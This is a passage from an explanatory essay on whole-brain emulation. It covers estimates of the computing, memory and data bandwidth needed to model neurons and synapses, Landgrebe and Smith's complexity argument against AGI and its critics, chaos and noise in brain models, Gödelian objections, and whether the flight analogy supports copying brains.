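Carlsmith scaled this up to a whole brain. The seven-layer network takes about 20 billion operations per second, so 100 billion such neurons would take 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>. But he doubts that matching the brain's abilities requires so much. The seven-layer network gives only an upper limit, because a smaller one might do the same job, and Beniaguev and colleagues released their data so that others could look for one. Their standard of accuracy was also strict. Carlsmith lists earlier work with looser targets,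 including a 2003 study in which Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to explain 94 per cent of the variance in a detailed pyramidal neuron model.

A third doubt is that the size of the network may reflect how hard a neuron is to predict, rather than how much the neuron can do. Carlsmith points out that forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing this directly by training a real pyramidal cell on a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn this.

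Carlsmith also describes a reason to expect dendrites to add little computation, which he credits to Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic. A point neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one nonlinear function, such as a threshold, takes 1,010 operations, counting one per addition and ten for the function. If the inputs are divided among ten dendritic branches that each apply their own function before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of such functions can't exceed the number of inputs, which would cap the increase at about elevenfold. The argument is weaker if the computer skips synapses that have received no spike, since it may still have to evaluate every branch at every step.

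The experiment is partly encouraging for brain emulation, because in the early version the artificial network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it replaced. But the detailed model was itself a simulation, so the experiment can't show whether that model left out something real neurons need.

### The dispute over other ingredients

Even a perfect model of neurons and ordinary synapses might not be enough to copy a brain. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, alter how neurons respond, often over a wide area. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 of them, compared with about 10 major neurotransmitters. They judged that an emulation would probably need to include all the neuromodulators' interactions, because neuromodulation affects mood, learning and perception. Researchers can't yet observe most of these chemicals in action. Zanichelli and colleagues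 found validated fluorescent sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides.

Glia, long thought to do little beyond supporting neurons, can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, and waves of calcium spread through glial networks. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation would need at least ten times more storage if it had to reproduce this signalling in fine detail. Current can also flow continuously through gap junctions, so a program can't simply wait for a spike before updating the cells on either side.

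The strongest case is for including plasticity, the changes that experience makes to neurons and synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation whose synapses never changed would be like a severely confused person who can't form new long-term memories. Many models include a rule that strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. Real plasticity may also require changes in which genes are active, and nobody knows whether a model has to include those changes or whether a simpler rule can summarise them.

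People who think a modeller can leave most of this out usually argue from how cells affect one another. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can matter to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore the rest of the chemistry. He adds that many of the extra processes are slow. Neuromodulators often act over seconds, and glial calcium changes about as slowly, so a computer could update them far less often than the voltages of neurons. This is a good argument about how much computation a model needs, but slow processes still affect behaviour, and researchers have to measure them before a program can include them.

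A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters produces rhythms that control the stomach's muscles. Simple Hodgkin-Huxley neurons without dendrites reproduce these rhythms well, which gives some support to those who think a simplified copy would be enough. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of the circuit and found that very different settings gave very similar rhythms. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that the real one also switches smoothly between ways of working, which most models can't do. A simplified model can therefore seem complete until someone tests it under new conditions.

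The success of simple models may also be misleading, because researchers have mostly modelled the circuits that are easiest to study. Most participants at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation in Oxford thought an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between a model of spiking neurons and one that tracks metabolic chemicals in each part of a cell. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the second model would need ten million times as much computing power as the first.

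Experiments could narrow down how much detail a copy would need. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which details a model needs to behave like the animal. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest starting with the most detailed model possible and simplifying it until its behaviour changes. Either method could show that a copy of a worm's brain needs a certain biological detail, but that result might not hold for people.

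### Why the estimates of computing power differ

| Estimate | What the computer would have to do | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Match the retina's work, scaled up to the brain | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Carlsmith | Match human abilities, judging by the signals between cells | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulate the average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> |
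| Same | Emulate spiking point neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Same | Emulate compartments with ion channels | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Same | Add the chemicals of metabolism | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Same | Add proteins and where they are in the cell | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Same | Emulate single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> |

The lowest estimates come from people who ask how much computation it would take to match what the brain can do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with a billion calculations per second, and multiplied by 100,000 to cover the whole brain. This method avoids the question of biological detail, but it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina. Carlsmith gives the method less weight because of this assumption and because more recent models of retinal cells require far more calculations.

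He bases his own range on the number of spikes that reach synapses each second. With 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes per second. He allows 1 to 100 operations for each spike, and finds a similar range for working out when neurons fire. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match human abilities, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. Some older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second at each synapse, which alone raises the result a hundredfold or more.

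AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, instead estimated the brain's communication, meaning how many of its connections carry a signal each second. It then assumed, without investigating, that brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as computers, which gives roughly 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

Sandberg and Bostrom get higher figures because they are estimating what emulation requires, and because they multiply the number of parts by the number of time steps, whether or not anything happens in a step. Their figure for spiking neurons also seems to contain an arithmetic error, as Carlsmith noticed. They assume 10<sup>15</sup> connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps per second, which gives 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, not 10<sup>18</sup>.

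Physics gives some reason to doubt that the brain's abilities depend on the levels of detail that take the most computation to simulate. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about 10<sup>22</sup> irreversible operations per second. Simulating the level that includes metabolism would take a thousand times as many. Most of the arithmetic would therefore seem to go into tracking chemistry rather than anything the brain computes. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive.

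Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needed to emulate a human brain in two scenarios. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effects rise and fade. The other uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses. They conclude that either would need a very large cluster, but one no more powerful than Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips with a theoretical peak above 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. Both scenarios leave out neuromodulation, glia and long-term plasticity, so neither emulation could form lasting memories. The estimates cover only running a model, and fitting it to a real brain beforehand could take much more computing.

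### One estimate worked through

Take the 164 trillion synapses of the human neocortex, and suppose that updating one takes 10 operations. If the program updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, it makes 10,000 rounds of updates per second:

164 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> × 10 ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s.

Now suppose that it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and that this happens about once per second:

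164 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1 × 10 ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

The second figure is 10,000 times smaller because the first program spends nearly all its time updating synapses where no spike has just arrived. If a synapse's state follows a known curve between spikes, the program can skip those updates without losing accuracy and calculate the change when the next spike arrives. At ten spikes per second, the second figure would be only 1,000 times smaller.

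The same method saves little on neurons. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets an input every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so updating it only when inputs arrive takes about as much computation as updating it at every step. Once a program stops updating idle synapses, the total computation depends largely on the neuron model. At 40 operations per millisecond, leaky integrate-and-fire models of the cortex's 16 billion neurons would add 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, bringing the total with the synapses to about 2.3 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would add 9.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>, nearly 60 times the computation for the synapses.

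El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs 1.74 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Updating every synapse at every step would take more than nine such machines, but the spike-driven version with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would use less than a tenth of one. Colossus 2 has the performance of 1.475 million H100s, each of which can do about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations per second. Its peak is therefore around 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, or 90 times what updating every synapse at every step requires. It is still about seven times too slow for Sandberg and Bostrom's level with ion channels in every compartment, and nearly 7,000 times too slow for the level with metabolism.

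### Memory and data links

By this count, the least demanding version needs only as much arithmetic as two or three H100s can do, but it would not fit in their memory. The wiring list alone takes 0.9 petabytes, and storing one changing quantity per synapse at the usual 32 bits brings the total to about 1.6 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take nearly 20,000 of them. El Capitan, with 5.4 petabytes of memory, could hold it.

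In 2005, Izhikevich simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. He didn't have enough memory to store its connections, so his program regenerated them whenever it needed them. That works for a random network, which a short rule can reproduce, but there is no such rule for a particular person's brain wiring.

The processors also have to read the model's data from memory, as well as store it. A program that updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds has to read at least 4 bytes per synapse 10,000 times per second, or about 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> bytes per second. An H100 can read a little over 3 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. Reading the data would therefore take about two million H100s, although 16,000 could do the arithmetic.

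Spike-driven programs fetch much less data, but they depend more on the links between chips. At one spike per neuron per second, the cortex produces 16 billion spikes every second. A single neuron's 10,000 synapses could be spread over thousands of chips, all of which need to receive the spike on time. Neuromorphic chips work this way, but graphics chips and their software mostly don't support it well. The approach also suits some models poorly, including Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, whose voltage and channels change continuously between spikes.

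Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold, memory speed 1.6-fold, and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates would make arithmetic about 59,000 times faster, but memory only 110 times faster and links 29 times faster. Extra biological detail makes the memory shortage worse because it enlarges the model. If each synapse needed ten changing quantities instead of one, the model would grow from 1.6 to 7.5 petabytes, more than the supercomputer El Capitan can hold in memory.

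## Whether a system as complex as the brain can be modelled at all

Estimates of the computing power needed to run a brain model assume that somebody could write the model down. Jobst Landgrebe, a biochemist who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, deny this. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that no machine will ever equal the intelligence of a person, or even of a crow, however fast computers become. The second edition (2025) keeps the argument and adds a chapter on physics. They accept that the brain obeys physical laws, but they think mathematics can't turn those laws into a usable model of anything so complex. Walid Saba, an AI researcher who reviewed the first edition in 2022, called this perhaps the strongest argument yet against human-level AI.

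### The argument step by step

In slightly simplified form, the argument runs as follows.

1. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that is at least as intelligent as a person, or that copes with the human world about as well.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
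4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

The everyday complexity argument allows that a machine might do what the brain does without emulating it. Landgrebe and Smith deny this, claiming that emulation is the only way. They use "emulation" more broadly than Sandberg and Bostrom do. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, quotes their definition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). The definition covers any imitation of one thing's behaviour by another, so they mean to rule out simulations as well.

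In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can have a model of a complex system that is both "synoptic" and "adequate". An engineer could use a synoptic model to build the system or reproduce its behaviour, and an adequate model is accurate enough for the purpose at hand. Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, quotes their definitions in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). Landgrebe and Smith grant that a computer can partly emulate a complex system, as a forecast partly emulates the weather.

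### Seven features of a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith say that seven features mark a complex system. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, Simon (2023) sets out each feature and calls a system with all seven "fully complex".

| Feature | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change and evolution | The system gains and loses parts, and new kinds of part can appear | In an economy, firms open, close and invent new kinds of product |
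| Element-dependent interactions | What a part does depends on what kind of part it is | An enzyme acts only on certain molecules, whereas planets attract each other according to mass and distance alone |
| Force overlay | Several of the basic forces of physics act together | Gravity pulls blood towards the feet while electrical forces make the heart contract |
| Non-ergodicity | An average over many cases doesn't reveal how one case will go | A bet can pay well on average and still ruin most people who keep making it |
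| Drivenness | A supply of energy stops the system from settling down | Water in a pan keeps churning for as long as the stove is on |
| Context-dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting | Food starts outside the body and becomes part of it |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start grow into large ones | A slight error in today's temperatures spoils a forecast for next month |

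The mathematical part of the argument depends mainly on non-ergodicity. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate it with a bet that each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average over a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds, the average over all possible outcomes is about £13,150 because a few players win enormous sums, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence left.

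According to Landgrebe and Smith, a machine learning program is reliable only if new cases resemble the examples it learned from. They argue that no sample of past human behaviour can represent what people will do next, because people keep saying and doing new things.

Non-ergodicity is a difficulty for a system that learns only from records of behaviour. But a few lines of code can simulate the bet, so non-ergodicity doesn't by itself prevent anyone from modelling a system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the bet is too simple to generalise from. If so, the obstacle must be something else about real complex systems. An emulation built from measurements of a brain's wiring and cells would also depend less on past behaviour. It would need the rules by which neurons and synapses change, and those rules could stay the same while the behaviour they produce keeps changing.

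### "Nobody can yet" and "nobody ever could"

Landgrebe and Smith use "impossible" to mean mathematically impossible, so that no amount of data or computing power would help. One of their examples is the halting problem, which is to write a program that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no such program can exist, because assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction.

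Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind about the brain. They examine the known types of mathematical model and argue that each is inadequate. This shows, at most, that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully. It doesn't rule out a method that nobody has thought of. He also objects to their comparison between AGI and a perpetual motion machine, because no known law rules out AGI in the way that well-established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion.

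Landgrebe and Smith anticipated the reply about new mathematics. They answer that such mathematics would have to be a greater advance than Newton and Leibniz's calculus, and that physicists as eminent as Feynman and Heisenberg concluded it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. Saba objects that "never" is a very long time, but agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that no known mathematics describes the mind.

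Their definition is also a problem. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough for reliable technology. Complex systems then can't be modelled that well by definition, but somebody still has to show that the brain is one. If a complex system is instead anything with the seven features, the brain probably qualifies, but somebody has to show that nobody can model such systems well enough. The argument works only if both claims are true under the same definition. Rapaport also quotes the textbook they rely on, by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, which describes complex systems as "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith have answered that the word refers to processes in nature, not computer programs.

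Landgrebe and Smith state the claim more narrowly in their 2026 paper. They think people can't obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions needed to compute a complex system's behaviour, not that the behaviour would be uncomputable if people had the right equations. They are responding to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a conjecture that a universal computer (a quantum computer, in the physicist David Deutsch's version) can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. They object that the principle is unproven, and that applying it to a brain would require the quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, plus a description of the surroundings.

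That rules out copying a brain particle by particle, at least for any technology now imaginable. But 10<sup>26</sup> particles is about 600 billion for each synapse in the neocortex. If the brain has a level below which a modeller can ignore the details, as Sandberg and Bostrom assume, then a model could use a few measurements per synapse instead of tracking 600 billion particles. Landgrebe and Smith's argument therefore works only if the brain has no such level. They may be right, but finding out requires experiments, not just mathematics.

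Scientists can often approximate a system well enough even when they can't solve its equations exactly. Simon gives the example of NASA's DART mission, which hit an asteroid 160 metres across, 7 million miles from Earth, and changed its path. The equations for several bodies that attract each other have no general exact solution, and their motion can be chaotic. Simon admits that this is an easy case, because there are few bodies and they stay the same. He also admits that even NASA can't predict the weather a month ahead. In his longer paper he grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody can adequately model a fully complex system, and disputes what Landgrebe and Smith infer from this.

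### Building things that nobody can predict

Landgrebe and Smith apply their conclusion to any engineered machine, not just digital computers. They think engineers can only build what they can model mathematically, and that every machine is therefore a "logic system", one whose behaviour people can predict from equations and rules.

Saba disagrees. A program written in LISP can change its own behaviour as it runs. No general method can predict what such programs will do, since that would amount to solving the halting problem, but ordinary computers can still run them. Rapaport similarly argues that people have built steam engines and computers, which he says Landgrebe and Smith themselves give as examples of systems too complex to analyse fully.

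Simon thinks that digital systems may themselves have the seven features. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a simple rule, but the only general way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. When engineers train an artificial neural network, its parameters keep changing, small differences can lead it to different results, and it can get stuck in a poor solution. Landgrebe and Smith have replied that a program whose output resembles that of a complex system is still a logic system. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the resemblance must always fall short, and a close enough resemblance is sufficient to match the complex system's abilities.

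Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), by an anonymous reader of the blog, suggests a different conclusion. People often build things they don't understand, so the complexity of an intelligent machine might not stop them from making it, but might stop them from proving that it will behave safely.

### How good a model has to be

The claim that AGI requires emulation rests partly on how well people handle a complex world. In Simon's reconstruction of the argument, people cope with complex systems such as the weather, markets and each other, but a computer could do so only by modelling them adequately, which nobody can do, so people don't cope by computing. He objects that "cope" has two meanings. People don't cope in the sense of doing as well as somebody with an adequate model would. For example, they can't tell whether it will rain at three o'clock a month from now, so they pack both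 an umbrella and suntan lotion. They do cope in the sense of muddling through with rules of thumb, but a computer can use rules of thumb too.

Landgrebe and Smith deny having argued this way in the book. Still, their definition of AGI includes a machine that copes with the world about as well as people do, so the human standard matters. Rapaport thinks they demand too much. They write that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks, and that a program with an inadequate model of language will miss a pun or respond to a cry for help with a routine question. Rapaport points out that people also miss puns and mishandle emergencies. A self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it doesn't need a mathematical proof that it will have none.

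Rapaport takes "adequate" to mean perfect, which is unfair because Landgrebe and Smith define it relative to a purpose. But he is right to ask about the purpose. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. He adds that every model, including the one in a person's head, leaves things out, and that an animal that tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

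He also doubts that emulation is the only route to AGI, and compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who conclude that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. The most direct way to test this is to see what AI systems can do without a model of the brain, although Landgrebe and Smith dispute that benchmark scores measure general ability.

### Chaos and prediction

Chaos seems to threaten emulation more directly. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith as saying that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". Researchers disagree about whether a healthy brain is chaotic. It might instead operate close to a critical point, where activity neither dies out nor spreads without limit. Simon reports that some modelling and brain imaging suggest chaos or weak chaos in certain cases.

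A one-line formula shows what follows. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1 and replace it with

4*x*(1 − *x*)

then do the same to the result, and so on. Starting from 0.3, the next values are 0.84, 0.5376 and 0.9943. Now start a second run from 0.300001, a difference of one part in a million.

| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0879 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
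| 15 | 0.1770 | 0.1505 |
| 20 | 0.9418 | 0.0331 |

The gap between the two runs doubles at each step on average, so after twenty steps it is about a million times larger. After that, the second run is useless for predicting the first. Better measurement helps very little, because starting the runs a thousand times closer together would delay their separation by only about ten steps.

The long-run statistics are the same for almost every starting value. The run spends about 20 per cent of its steps below 0.1, another 20 per cent above 0.9, and 13 per cent between 0.4 and 0.6, and its average is 0.5. So a person who got the starting value slightly wrong would lose track of the original run within twenty steps, but would still produce a run with the same statistics.

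A mistake in the formula is much more serious. If 3.83 is used instead of 4, a change of about 4 per cent, the run soon settles into repeating three numbers, roughly 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. The statistics are then wrong, and no choice of starting value usefully corrects them.

For a brain, the starting value corresponds to its exact state at one moment, and the formula corresponds to how its neurons and synapses respond and change. Because of chaos, an emulator can't predict for long what a particular brain will do, but the emulation can still behave like a brain. Simon draws the same distinction with hurricanes. Forecasters can't say to the minute when a particular storm will reach land, but they can build a model storm that behaves as hurricanes do. Similarly, an AGI only has to behave as brains do, without predicting what any particular brain will do.

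Copying a particular person is harder. When the person faces a close decision, the copy might choose differently, and their lives would then diverge. Simon points out that this has little to do with biology. Nobody can exactly reproduce an artificial neural network without knowing its parameters either, because one slightly stronger connection could change a decision and everything that follows from it.

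Landgrebe and Smith (2026) also object that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only "one trajectory" of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But a living brain also follows only one trajectory, and it is intelligent even though it cannot fully predict its environment, so a machine would not need to do more than that.

### The noise floor

If exact prediction is the wrong test, researchers can use Sandberg and Bostrom's looser one, which requires an emulation to stay within the range of what the original brain might have done. A brain responds a little differently each time the same situation is repeated, and researchers need to know the size of this variation, its noise floor, to apply the test.

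Suppose a neuron fires 8, 12, 9 and 11 spikes when an animal sees the same picture four times. A model that fires 9 spikes differs from these responses no more than they differ from each other, so trying to get closer would be pointless. A model that fires 25 is wrong. A model that fires exactly 10 every time has the right average but too little variation, which might matter if the brain uses its own unpredictability. Researchers would have to make such comparisons for many neurons at once, and for the whole animal's behaviour.

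The criterion is harder to apply over long periods. The formula above is ergodic, meaning that one long run has the same statistics as many separate runs, but a person's life is not. A chance meeting can change somebody's career, so two equally faithful emulations of one person could end up with quite different habits and skills. We would have to compare them with all the lives the person might have led, but we can observe only one. Even a short experiment can never be repeated exactly, because the brain remembers the first attempt.

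Like the simple models of the crab's stomach circuit, an emulation might work in familiar conditions and fail in new ones. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that the hard part is finding the right rules, and that tolerance for noise doesn't supply them. Chaos rules out forecasting exactly what one brain will do far into the future, but it doesn't rule out digital emulation or any other engineered circuit.

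### Whether thought is computable

An older objection starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving things, that is consistent and strong enough for simple arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence which means, in effect, that the system can't prove that very sentence. Because the system is consistent, it can't prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

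The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that minds differ from machines. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his claim that every machine is a concrete version of some formal system. Lucas thought that a person can see that each such system's Gödel sentence is true, although the machine can't prove it. He concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a version of this argument.

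The weak point is the claim that people can always see that the sentence is true. To see this, they would have to know that the system is consistent. That may be easy for a short list of axioms, but a formal system that described everything a brain does would be immensely long, and nobody could check it by inspection. Simon calls the claim problematic for this sort of reason. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes a different answer from Turing, who said that the argument works only for machines that never make mistakes, and that intelligence doesn't require infallibility. People make mistakes in mathematics, so they may not be consistent formal systems themselves.

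If the argument succeeded, it would rule out digital emulation of a human mathematician, because a digital computer can only follow algorithms. It would not rule out every engineered circuit, because if brains use some physical process that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers might learn to build devices that use it too. Nicolelis's claim that no algorithm can describe the brain, if true, would also rule out digital emulation but not every engineered circuit.

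Landgrebe and Smith's case doesn't depend on this argument. As Simon notes, people might be able to handle a complex world by computation alone and still know some truths that no machine can prove, or they might need more than computation to handle it and know no such truths.

### Whether the brain is a computer

Some neuroscientists think comparing the brain to a computer is a mistake. Romain Brette, in an excerpt from *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), argues that the brain is not literally a computer because nobody can program it. To program something, a user has to be able to change part of it at will so that it carries out instructions.

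Evolution selects among random changes without a goal, so it doesn't program brains. Learning isn't programming either, because a synapse changes according to its own biological processes, and a cat, for example, can't program itself to play chess.

Brette also explains why people make this mistake. McCulloch and Pitts showed that a network of on/off neurons can carry out any logical function if somebody chooses the right connections. In such a model, the neurons' activity changes as the model runs, but the connection weights stay fixed until the modeller changes them. A brain has no outside modeller, and its weights change along with everything else. Brette adds that a heap of transistors could also carry out any computation if somebody wired it correctly, but that this doesn't make the heap a computer.

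Brette's argument seems right about programmability, but it doesn't rule out digital emulation or any other engineered circuit. Meteorologists simulate thunderstorms on computers even though nobody can program a thunderstorm. The argument does count against a model without plasticity.

Whether the brain computes is a separate question from whether it is a programmable computer. In The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debated whether "computation" is a useful word for brain activity. The answer affects how much biology an engineer can leave out. If the brain carries out computations that scientists can identify, a circuit could carry out the same ones without reproducing the cells that perform them. If it doesn't, an emulator would have to model the physical processes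 themselves, as meteorologists do with the weather, and might need much finer detail.

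## The argument from precedent, premise by premise

Even if no theorem rules out a copied brain, we still need a reason to expect one. People usually argue from precedent that because engineers learned to build machines that fly, as birds do, they can also learn to build machines that do what brains do. "The argument from precedent" can refer to three different inferences, which support different conclusions.

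### Induction, analogy and existence proof

According to the argument from precedent, engineers will probably match nature at thinking because they have matched it at flying, travelling underwater and lifting heavy loads. This induction can only support a conclusion about the kind of match found in those cases. A submarine does some of what a whale does without containing anything like a whale's muscles. Such cases therefore support a prediction about what machines will be able to do, but have no bearing on whether engineers can emulate the brain.

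An analogy can start from a single case if the new case resembles it in whatever explains the result. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. A brain looks nothing like a wing, but the analogy could still hold if brains are related to circuits as birds are to aeroplanes.

An existence proof doesn't depend on any other technology. Brains exist, and everything that exists obeys the laws of physics, so those laws permit a brain. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes Hans Moravec making the same point about flight: birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility before our culture mastered it". The premises are very hard to deny, but the conclusion is modest. The Sun proves that stars are possible, but nobody can build one. Similarly,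 a brain proves that living cells can do what brains do on about 20 watts, but not that transistors can, or that people could ever assemble anything comparable.

| Inference | Match in parts | Match by emulation | Match in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction from other technologies | No support, since their builders weren't trying to equal nature's number of parts | No support, unless the earlier machines copied nature's mechanisms | Engineers will probably succeed |
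| Analogy with flight | No support | No support, since aeroplanes don't work as birds do | Success is plausible, if the brain resembles flight in the right respects |
| Existence proof | Physics permits an object with that many parts | Physics permits those causal steps in living cells | Physics permits those abilities in at least one kind of object |

### How to judge an analogy

Philosophers have long studied analogies, partly because ones that look similar have turned out so differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form: one thing resembles another in certain respects and has some further feature, so the other has it too. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path. Metal points attracted the fluid, so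 he suggested that they would also attract lightning, and he was right. In 1785 Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the Sun and rotate as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well have inhabitants.

Counting similarities doesn't separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton describes several analogies that failed despite strong support. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid spreads out, so physicists inferred that the total amount of heat never changes. By the mid-nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work. Physicists also wrongly inferred that light needs something to travel through, because sound and water waves do. Norton points out that textbook warnings against "false analogies" would hardly have helped those physicists, because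 their analogies looked strong until somebody discovered new facts.

Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for a good argument from analogy in 1966. The two things must share observable properties. In the known case, those properties must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over. And the new case must not lack any essential property of the known one. The comparison between heat and fluids fails the last requirement, since fluids keep their total quantity and heat doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Hesse's list as too strict. Mathematicians, for example, draw good analogies between things with no observable properties. Which differences count as essential also depends on what somebody is trying to infer.

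In 2010, Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, replaced the list with two conditions. The first, which he calls prior association, requires a stated link in the known case between the similarities and the feature in question. The second, which he calls potential for generalisation, requires reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the new case, with no critical difference preventing it.

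One of the encyclopedia's examples from geometry shows what such a link looks like. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube should have the largest volume. The link in the first case is a proof. A rectangle's area is the product of its two sides, the perimeter fixes their sum, and a product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. Now take a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*. Its faces have areas *ab*, *bc* and *ca*, the surface area fixes their sum, and their product is

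*ab* × *bc* × *ca* = (*abc*)<sup>2</sup>,

which is the square of the volume. The volume is therefore largest when the faces are equal, and the box is a cube. The reason carried over, although rectangles and boxes differ in plenty of other ways.

An analogy that meets Bartha's conditions makes its conclusion plausible. Sometimes "plausible" means fairly probable, but often it means only that the idea deserves investigation, as when Franklin ended his list by asking for the experiment.

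### "Birds fly, aeroplanes fly, so brains can be copied"

The slogan has trouble meeting Hesse's requirement of observable similarity. Birds and brains are both living tissue that evolved, but they have little else observable in common. That might not matter, given the criticism of the requirement. The causal requirement is a more serious problem. Roughly speaking, aeroplanes succeeded because air pushes up on a moving wing of the right shape, whatever the wing is made of, and because engines had become powerful enough for their weight, not because birds are products of nature.

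That explanation is the link Bartha asks for, and a similar one may apply to the brain. A brain's abilities may depend on the pattern of its signals and not on the material that carries them, and computers may be becoming powerful enough to produce the same abilities. If both are true, circuits could do what brains do. Nobody has found a critical difference that rules this out, so the analogy justifies investigating the possibility. It gives much less reason to call success probable, because opponents dispute the claim that abilities don't depend on material.

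The slogan fails at the earlier stage as an argument for copying the brain. Aeroplanes aren't copies of birds, so the case of flight doesn't link copying to success. Finding more similarities between birds and brains wouldn't fix this.

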